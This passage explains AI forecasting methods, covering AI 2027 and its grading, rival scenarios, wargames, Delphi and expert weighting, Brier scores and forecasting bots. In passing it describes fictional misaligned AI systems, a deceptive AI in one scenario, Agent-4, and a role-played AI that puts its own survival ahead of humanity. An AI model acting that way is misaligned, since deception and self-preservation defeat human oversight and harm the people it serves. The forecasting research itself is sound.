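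### Should scenarios have probabilities?

All three organisations decline to say how likely their scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided they would distract readers from thinking about each possibility. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict AI progress. Probabilities might also lead officials to ignore an unlikely scenario that would be very damaging.

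Leaving out probabilities has drawbacks too. A reader who sees five scenarios may give each a 20 per cent chance, or assume that the middle one is the most likely. Users also have to decide how much attention each scenario deserves. The health department made such a decision, without using numbers, when it set aside Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

Forecasters cannot simply assign probabilities to the UK's five scenarios, because the Government Office for Science says that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will combine elements of each. Broad classes are better suited to probabilities than detailed stories. Forecasters could estimate the chances of slower, continued and accelerating progress, which are mutually exclusive if their boundaries are defined, and then estimate unemployment within each, as Karger and colleagues asked people to do. Their figure of 14 per cent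 for rapid progress does not apply to Take-Off, because the two descriptions differ and Take-Off also includes a deceptive AI system and a tense arms race.

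## What can one detailed story or a role-play exercise show?

Forecasters can describe a single future step by step, with dates and numbers. A role-play exercise also produces a single story, but a group makes it up, with each person playing a government, a company or some other actor. Both methods help people see how one event could lead to another, but neither shows how likely the whole story is. Each added detail can only make the story less likely.

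### Why write out one future?

Suppose someone predicts that AI will cut an insurer's claims staff from 1,000 to 200 in five years without redundancies, because the company will simply stop hiring. Filling in each year tests whether this is plausible. If 8 per cent of the staff leave annually, about 659 (1,000 × 0.92⁵) will still be there after five years. To get down to 200, about 28 per cent would have to leave every year, so the writer has to add redundancies or explain why so many people resign. Redundancies would give the union a reason to strike, and a strike would change what happens the year after.

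When the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that they write in such detail to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. The detail also lets critics be specific. A reader can point to the month in which a dated story stops being believable, whereas a claim like "AI will transform society" is hard to argue with.

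Authors can also change one part of a finished story and see what follows. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*, including how a misaligned AI called Agent-4 acts, and keeps the timeline the same. It isn't a clean experiment, because the new story also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive, and the people who chose the changes also decided what each would lead to.

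### How *AI 2027* was made

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, according to a summary that Effective Altruism Forum user Manuel copied from its website. The writers ran roughly 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people, according to a teaching guide to it.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research, and China's government pours resources into catching up. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating programming to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, depending on choices made by a few powerful groups. The story's writers later described these extreme endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The years before the split are more mixed, with useful but unreliable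 agents, rising revenues and growing security worries. Most claims that anyone can check so far come from those years.

Critics have also bet on how accurate *AI 2027* will prove. The AI Futures Project's post on reactions to the story lists a bet with Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment. He bet that by April 2028 the story would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet is worth taking only if he is at least 89 per cent sure. The group wanted more bets, but found that most proposals depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

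### What does "65 per cent of the predicted pace" mean?

The group published its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. It estimated that quantitative progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Such a figure can be worked out from OpenAI's market value, for example, which was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, company values reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so the actual pace was 2/6, or about 33 per cent, of the predicted one. If the predicted level hasn't been reached yet, one can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain instead. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025.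 The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or about 19 per cent.

Other predictions did much better, and a single average doesn't show this spread. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and growth in computing power was mostly on schedule.

The average also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so a simple average would give that subject almost half the weight. The AI Futures Project combined the results by category instead, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of AI progress than direct measures of ability. Grouping by category is a reasonable choice, and it made the group's own forecast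 look worse.

Uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software research and development, scored only 17 per cent. A member of the grading team explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. For example, suppose forecasters think AI makes programmers 1.3 times as fast and expect this to rise to 1.5. They later decide that the real figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.33 at the end. The actual gain of 0.23 is larger than the expected 0.2, but the gain measured from the old starting point is only 0.03, which gives a pace of 15 per cent of the forecast.

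Mistakes in the original forecast also matter. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time was growing at only 66 per cent of the pace in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. It was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the group's model.

If events continue at 0.65 times the story's pace, its dates move later. The rapid takeoff begins in January 2027 in the story, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The takeoff ends 32 months after publication in the story, and that date moves to about May 2029. The group published almost the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes a constant pace, which is a strong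 assumption for a story whose main claim is that AI will speed up AI research.

### Did reality catch up with the story in 2026?

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent and used about 75 per cent for its calculations. At about 75 per cent, AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. This milestone is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

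The two assessments cover different predictions, so the rise from 65 to 75 per cent may not mean that progress moved closer to the story's pace. The August assessment dropped old forecasts, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly. If four predictions score 20, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, the average is 65. Dropping the lowest raises it to 80 without any new progress. Leaving out expired forecasts makes sense for estimating the current speed, but a fair record of the story's accuracy would include them.

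Some of the largest misses don't fit well into an average. In the story, China's government consolidates its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conclude that this had not happened. Their largest quantitative error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they think AI had become a much bigger topic. They may be right, but forecasters can protect almost any prediction by reinterpreting a measure after a disappointing result. The story also gave OpenBrain a lead of 3 to 9 months over its rivals, while the February assessment put the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. This could affect the ending, because a company with no lead can't easily slow down.

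A percentage also doesn't show whether writing a story helped. To test that, someone would have to compare *AI 2027* with a simple extension of the trends visible in April 2025. Both assessments came before the wave of mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, so a new one might give a higher figure.

### A story that stops short of superintelligence

*AI 2027* invited others to publish different timelines, and Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues responded in June 2025 with *A Medium Scenario*. Its central assumption is that very high intelligence needs more computing power than anyone can supply. In the scenario, AI agents are reliable and can work for long periods by the spring of 2027, but roughly 4 per cent of people are still smarter than the best models. Most jobs don't require someone that smart, so the agents can replace a large part of the workforce.

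In the scenario, reported unemployment in the United States reaches 6 per cent in the winter of 2026–27, 10 per cent in January 2028 and 25 per cent by the end of 2029, when the economy is growing by 20 per cent a year. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month. By 2035, medical research is moving three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, a third of Americans nominally have jobs, and most people spend their days on a social network where AI makes the content for each of them. These effects are far larger than the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect even if AI progress is rapid.

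In some areas it is now possible to compare the story with events.

| Forecast in *A Medium Scenario* | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A company modelled on Anthropic releases a particularly good coding agent | Winter 2025–26 | By early September 2025, Claude Code was already bringing in over $500 million a year |
| AI agents become about as reliable as people | Summer 2026 | In November 2026, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
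| Gains in AI's intelligence become harder and more expensive | Winter 2026–27 | Amodei reported that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 |
| AI can barely move AI research forward | Spring 2027 | In August 2026, preliminary tests showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in research judgement on checkable tasks |

The story underestimated how fast AI's best abilities would improve. But it has hiring for office work down by more than two-thirds by the autumn of 2026, with protests in response, and that was probably too fast, since job losses have so far been too small to test Kinder's prediction of a political backlash. The 6 per cent unemployment forecast is for the winter that has just begun.

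The two errors are related. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected reliability and long tasks to be largely solved while intelligence stalled. Late 2026 looks closer to the reverse, since AI settles famous open problems but still can't be trusted to do an ordinary job from start to finish. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues did accept that AI could surpass everyone on tasks with checkable answers, so the mathematical results damage their story less than they seem to. The general acceleration is harder to reconcile with it.

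The story's ending drew specific criticism because it was detailed. By 2035 the average woman has close to 0.1 children, which would make each generation about a twentieth the size of the last. A commenter objected that some people would still want children, for religious reasons for example, and that their communities would grow. Someone defending the story replied that, if the rest of it came true, there would be roughly a 70 per cent chance of a massive fall in population. This exchange turned a vague worry about addictive technology into a conditional forecast. The ending is also hard to classify, because many people would call such a collapse a catastrophe however comfortable the survivors were.

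### Stories that recommend

*AI 2027* and *A Medium Scenario* describe what might happen, while *AI 2040* describes what would follow if governments adopted Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI companies have to make their research public, and dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

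The AI Futures Project predicts what would happen if governments adopted Plan A, but not that they will adopt it. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the average person's real wealth would rise about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would take growth of about 70 per cent a year for ten years. Plan A is therefore a way of managing the years before superintelligence, and the project hopes that it ends in something much better than an intermediate future.

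They also use the story to test their own policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Suppose a city wants to tax AI agents to pay for retraining. In the story's second year, an insurer may move its agents to a data centre abroad, and the city has to decide how to collect the tax. A short list of policy principles could easily leave that question out.

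This scrutiny only covers the problems that somebody thinks of. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the announcement, praised the detail but thought the politics rested on unstated assumptions. He doubted that American leaders would come to see AI and relations with China as one problem by 2028. He also asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave the AI companies in private hands. A government takeover was a whole branch that he thought the story omitted.

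In *AI Pathways* (2025), the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, describes two hopeful futures for 2035. Neither depends on a company winning a race to superintelligence. In the first, people hold back from building highly autonomous general AI and instead develop powerful tools that they control. In the second, development is spread among many groups, which put defensive technologies first.

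Planners can use such a future for backcasting, in which they choose a desired end and work back to the present. Suppose the city council from earlier wants every displaced office worker to be able to start retraining within three months by 2036. A new college would need two years to clear its waiting list, so it must open by 2034. Building and staffing it would take three years, so the council must approve it by 2031. Winning national funding would take another two years, so the council must apply by 2029.

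If large job losses come in 2031 instead, the council should have applied in 2024. That deadline has passed, so the council needs a faster plan, such as short courses in rented rooms. Backcasting can expose a missed deadline like this without estimating how likely the goal is. But it can also make a goal look more achievable than it is, because planners start by assuming success and may stop looking once they find one route to it.

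### How do role-play exercises on AI work?

A single writer has to guess how every government and company would react, while in a role-play exercise different people make those decisions and can surprise each other. One well-documented example is *Intelligence Rising*, which began as an unnamed project by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the project's first two years, when the researchers ran more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions, including an online game and an educational board game.

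A game usually has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate and then take private and public actions, such as funding research, spying on a rival, breaking up a company or regulating a product. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers, and describes the new state of the world. At the end, the facilitator reveals any secrets, and the players discuss what surprised them and which results they found unrealistic.

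In a more structured version, eight people play the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited number of AI experts to divide between research and products. Players must develop basic technologies before more advanced ones, and they roll one die for each expert on a project. If a breakthrough needed at least one six, for example, a team with one expert would have a 17 per cent chance and a team with four would have 52 per cent.

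The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon with about a dozen players. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. One person played the American president, another played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to find out what the AI valued, and the result was that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. He admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

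Organisers have adapted the exercise to other dates and subjects. A version advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028, when a company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The organisers of Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* started from a forecast they called amateur. Players took roles in government, AI laboratories, animal farming and advocacy, and negotiated over four rounds in three hours.

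### What have the games found?

The largest body of experience comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on facilitators' memories of 43 games over four years. The game's developers found that technology firms generally end up in a race, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Firms often stress safety to governments but give it a lower priority internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Misinformation and bias tend to cause serious trouble well before the most powerful systems arrive. The games' outcomes vary widely.

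The finding about races is weaker because Avin and colleagues designed the game partly around competition. They made expertise scarce to create tension between players, and chose two rival countries and two rival companies as the main organisations. If 35 of 43 games ended in a race, the 81 per cent rate would apply to games under those rules, not to the real world. Firms' neglect of safety is more interesting because players chose it themselves, although they were probably more willing to take risks with an imaginary world than with the real one.

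In one of the early games, three players took the roles of presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and a facilitator decided how technology progressed and what their actions achieved. The game ended with an intermediate future. By 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. AGI reportedly existed, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Despite its apparent precision, the unemployment figure was the facilitator's choice, and another facilitator could have chosen 9 per cent after the same moves.

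Role-play can still improve forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Experts and novices were both very bad at predicting the parties' decisions when they were simply told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that took the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately. But those conflicts had definite parties and a decision to reach, while an AI game covers up to 16 years and depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Avin and colleagues also cite research in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role.

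A game is better at revealing gaps in a plan. If the person playing the defence secretary discovers in even one game that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, officials have enough reason to check whether the same is true of their own government. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that the quality of a role-play depends heavily on the group's expertise and facilitation, and that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail it. For instance, a group without anyone who understands labour law may produce a story about mass redundancies that no employer could legally carry out.

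### Does one vivid story anchor its readers?

People who read one detailed account may start to treat its dates and events as the default, and adjust too little when they imagine alternatives. Avin argues that fiction about AI can tie people to extreme or misleading ideas in this way and, when popular, keep other accounts from getting attention. *AI 2027* is a forecast, but it has characters, a plot and a date in its title. That date was earlier than some of its authors expected. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030.

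Kokotajlo's answer is that other people should write scenarios too, and he told Sun in an interview that he and his colleagues were "genuinely hoping to inspire lots of other people" to do so. That invitation led to *A Medium Scenario*, which differs enough from *AI 2027* to show how much depends on whether AI's intelligence stalls. This is a good answer for someone who reads both stories, but it does little for someone who knows only the famous *AI 2027*. The group's own exercises may add to the problem, since Adler and the other players spent an afternoon in a world where AI advanced at the pace of *AI 2027*.

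People may be less swayed by someone else's scenario after writing their own. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a workshop where people wrote scenarios and then revised them in groups of three. The groups asked questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if a particular scenario came true up to a certain stage. To answer, participants had to decide which events would change their minds, which they could do without believing the rest of the scenario. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and people generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers did not report whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

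## How can expert judgement be structured and checked?

The simplest way to get a forecast from a group of experts is to ask them together, but the first person to speak can pull the others' answers towards their own, and the most confident person may have a poor record that nobody has checked. Several procedures address these problems by controlling when experts see each other's answers or by scoring their past forecasts. These procedures need precise questions, so an analyst studying an intermediate AI future first has to break it into measurable parts.

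### Asking people separately, then together

Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer a question separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the participants answer again. This usually continues for two to four rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

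Suppose the city council from earlier asks five experts what percentage of the city's office jobs AI will eliminate by 2035. They answer 5, 10, 12, 20 and 60, with a median of 12. The person who answered 60 explains that one insurer employs a third of the city's office workers and plans to automate its claims department. The others didn't know this, but one of them knows that the insurer has promised its union not to make anyone redundant before 2032. In the second round the answers are 10, 18, 20, 25 and 50, with a median of 20.

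Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence for the method, although many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions. Answers tend to converge between rounds, either because people have learned something or because they don't want to stand out, so a narrower range is not in itself a sign of accuracy.

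The IDEA protocol is a more recent variant that allows open discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each person researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. *Discuss.* The group sees all the answers without names, then talks about the evidence and about what the question means. Nobody has to agree.
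3. *Estimate.* Each person privately gives a second set of answers.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator averages the second set.

The percentage in the first step makes experts' ranges comparable. If one expert's best guess is 18, with a range of 10 to 30 and 60 per cent confidence, the facilitator can stretch the range to 80 per cent confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The low end becomes 18 − 8 × 1.33 = 7.3 and the high end becomes 18 + 12 × 1.33 = 34. This is a rule of thumb, but without it one expert's range could be wider than another's only because it was given at a higher confidence level.

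Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study in which 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always closer to the real values than the individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which is also common in questions about AI.

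### Giving more weight to people with better records

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile.

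Suppose the counts for one expert are 2, 8, 8 and 2. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance about 62 per cent of the time, so her calibration score is 0.62. Another expert's counts are 6, 3, 5 and 6. His ranges missed the true value 12 times, when the expected number of misses was two, so his score is about one in a million. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The second expert's opinion therefore has almost no effect on the result, regardless of his reputation.

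In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this weighting with equal weighting in 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Its advantage came mainly from much narrower ranges, and its calibration on the questions used for checking was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting. A planner who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

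The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast three events, and only the first occurs.

| | Event 1 (happens) | Event 2 (doesn't) | Event 3 (doesn't) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
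| Ana | 80% | 60% | 10% | (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.14 |
| Ben | 95% | 90% | 40% | (0.0025 + 0.81 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.32 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Ben was closer on the first event but scored worse than someone who answered 50 per cent every time, mostly because of one confident mistake. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so forecasters have to be compared on the same questions.

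According to Karger and colleagues, most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Some people in any large tournament will finish near the top by luck, but they usually won't repeat it. Researchers who followed the superforecasters found that they stayed accurate for several years.

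Pooling forecasts can improve on even good individual forecasters. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with strong records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the average away from 50 per cent. For example, if the average is 70 per cent, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Squaring the odds gives 5.44, which is a probability of 84 per cent. This adjustment makes sense if each person has different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them does, but the higher figure is overconfident if they have all read the same article.

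Pooling ranges involves a similar choice. Karger and colleagues' main method takes the median of the economists' low figures and the median of their high figures, which gives a range of 1.2 to 5.5 per cent for annual growth in 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid. Their other method averages the economists' whole probability distributions, which gives 1.2 to 6.4 per cent. The second range is wider because it includes disagreement between economists as well as each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the first method may be more accurate, but the second is more useful for seeing how far apart credible opinions are.

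### How can a vague future be turned into questions?

The forecast "AI's effects will be mixed" is too vague to score, but an analyst can replace it with several indicators, each with a data source and a date. For the United States in 2040, a mixed outcome might mean that median household income is higher than today's after inflation, that labour force participation is below 58 per cent, and that average life satisfaction has fallen. The thresholds are arbitrary, and the indicators leave out surveillance, war and much else, but two people who use them can find out whether they disagree about incomes, jobs or life satisfaction.

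Questions about capabilities need equally careful wording. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, an ability counted only if the computing cost no more than the salary of a human professional working on the task for the same time. One question asked about a household robot that can match the median person at four or more of five chores, such as laundry and unloading groceries, in more than 99 per cent of attempts. Without the percentage, readers could have disagreed about whether one successful video was enough or the robot had to succeed every time.

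The next step is to ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20 per cent chance that participation will be below 58 per cent in 2040 if AI progress is slow, 35 per cent if it is moderate and 65 per cent if it is rapid. Weighting these estimates by the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios gives an overall chance of 0.39 × 20 + 0.47 × 35 + 0.14 × 65 = 33 per cent. If news about AI later changes the scenario probabilities to 20, 40 and 40 per cent, the forecaster can raise the overall chance to 44 per cent without rethinking the labour market.

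Conditional forecasts can also concern policies. Karger and colleagues described a programme that would pay displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for training, for up to two years, and asked economists to forecast its effects by 2030. The median economist expected it to raise participation by half a percentage point, or by a full point if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues estimate that one point is about 2.76 million people. Nearly 72 per cent of the economists supported the programme, but the median economist saw only a 10 per cent chance that the United States would adopt it or something similar by the end of 2026.

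The wording of such questions matters, because a condition can be associated with an outcome without causing it. Cities may build training colleges because they expect heavy job losses. A forecaster could then correctly give a higher chance of unemployment in cities with a new college, even if every college reduces unemployment. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for each policy's effect in isolation. But nobody can observe the same country with and without the policy, so such an estimate is much harder to check than an ordinary forecast. Forecasts for the three AI scenarios have a related weakness, because at most one scenario will come about and the forecasts for the others will never be scored.

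### Do the economists' figures fit together?

Someone who gives both conditional forecasts and an overall forecast has in effect answered the same question twice, so an analyst can check one answer against the other. The economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress average probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 per cent. Their median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 were 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 per cent in the three scenarios. The weighted average is

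0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 0.77 + 1.33 + 0.49 = 2.6 per cent.

Their direct answer was 2.5 per cent, so the figures agree closely. For 2025–2029, the same calculation gives 2.47 per cent, and the direct answer was again 2.5 per cent.

The weighted-average rule holds for means, and these growth figures are medians, so a small gap would not have meant that anyone had made a mistake. If someone sees an 86 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 14 per cent chance of 10 per cent growth, her mean forecast is 3.1 per cent. Her median is 2 per cent, because she thinks 2 per cent growth is more likely than not.

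Combining people can create a gap too. In this invented example, each person's overall forecast follows exactly from their other answers:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if not rapid | Growth if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Second economist | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Third economist | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |

The average forecast gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. The median growth forecast is 4 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent without it. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 2.4 per cent, but the median overall forecast is 2.1 per cent.

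The AI experts' figures fit less well. Weighting their growth forecasts of 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 per cent by their probabilities of 38.1, 45.9 and 16.1 per cent gives an average of 3.7 per cent for the late 2040s, but their direct forecast was 3.0 per cent. A few very high forecasts may explain the gap, as in the invented example, since a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 per cent after rapid progress. Some may also have thought less about rapid progress when they gave their overall forecast, but testing either explanation would require the individual answers.

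Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind on each participant and asked the experts to review odd answers. Their weighted-average check was very lenient. As published, it flags an economist whose direct answer is 2.5 per cent only if the other answers imply growth above 15 per cent or below −10 per cent. A second, stricter check, which is valid for medians as well as means, requires a person's overall forecast to lie between their lowest and highest conditional forecasts. The researchers dropped answers that still failed this test, and the final growth figures for 2050 include 64 of the 69 economists but only 286 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to correct their answers. The checks changed the overall results little, and a forecast that is consistent enough to pass them can still be wrong.

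### How have forecasts about AI turned out?

AI Digest ran a survey around the beginning of 2025 in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
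| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group expected large gains on all five tests, and its forecasts for two of them were almost exactly right. That is impressive for a year in which scores rose so much, although the starting points make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. OpenAI's o3 model raised the mathematics score to 24 per cent and the software score to about 72 per cent around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference figures only several weeks after the survey opened.

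Revenue was the forecasters' largest numerical underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Had the survey given the correct total of about $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, still far below the result. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not sceptics about AI. They also overestimated public concern, so not all their errors suggest caution.

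The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Questions for 2040 are much more likely to lose their data source like this.

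Another forecast was nearly overtaken while the survey was still open. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI had made about 84 per cent of the gain that experts expected by December. Because a record can only go up, the experts' forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of 2026, but progress sped up.

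The panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems each with a $1 million prize, was also answered early. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81 per cent, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 per cent or less. In November 2026, 14 years before the deadline, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

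A forecast of 60 per cent gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 here, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81 per cent and 0.49 for 30 per cent. But the score does not depend on how early the event came. If the chance had been the same every year, a 60 per cent chance by 2040 would have meant about 6 per cent a year, or roughly 8 per cent by November 2026. Most experts probably expected the annual chance to rise over time, which would make the early date even more surprising. A panel that wants to be tested on timing should ask for the probability by several dates.

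In these examples, forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and earnings more often than they overestimated them. But the examples are few, and some forecasts were too high, including the median forecast for software repair in 2025 and several predictions for that year in *AI 2027*. This evidence does not justify shifting every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount. There is also very little evidence on forecasts about jobs, wages or politics, because few of them have reached their target dates.

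### Can AI systems do the forecasting?

AI systems have become serious forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a contest in which bots answered 348 questions and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 96 of them. The professionals won by about 20 points per question. Metaculus bases these points on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave that outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher than the bots did, for example 61 per cent instead of 50.

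The gap almost disappeared in a larger contest that Metaculus ran in early 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August the ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. He reports a similarly small gap in the spring. In *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AFP (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The Cup is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

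Rankings in these contests can mislead because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3 per cent. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions, which is below the middle.

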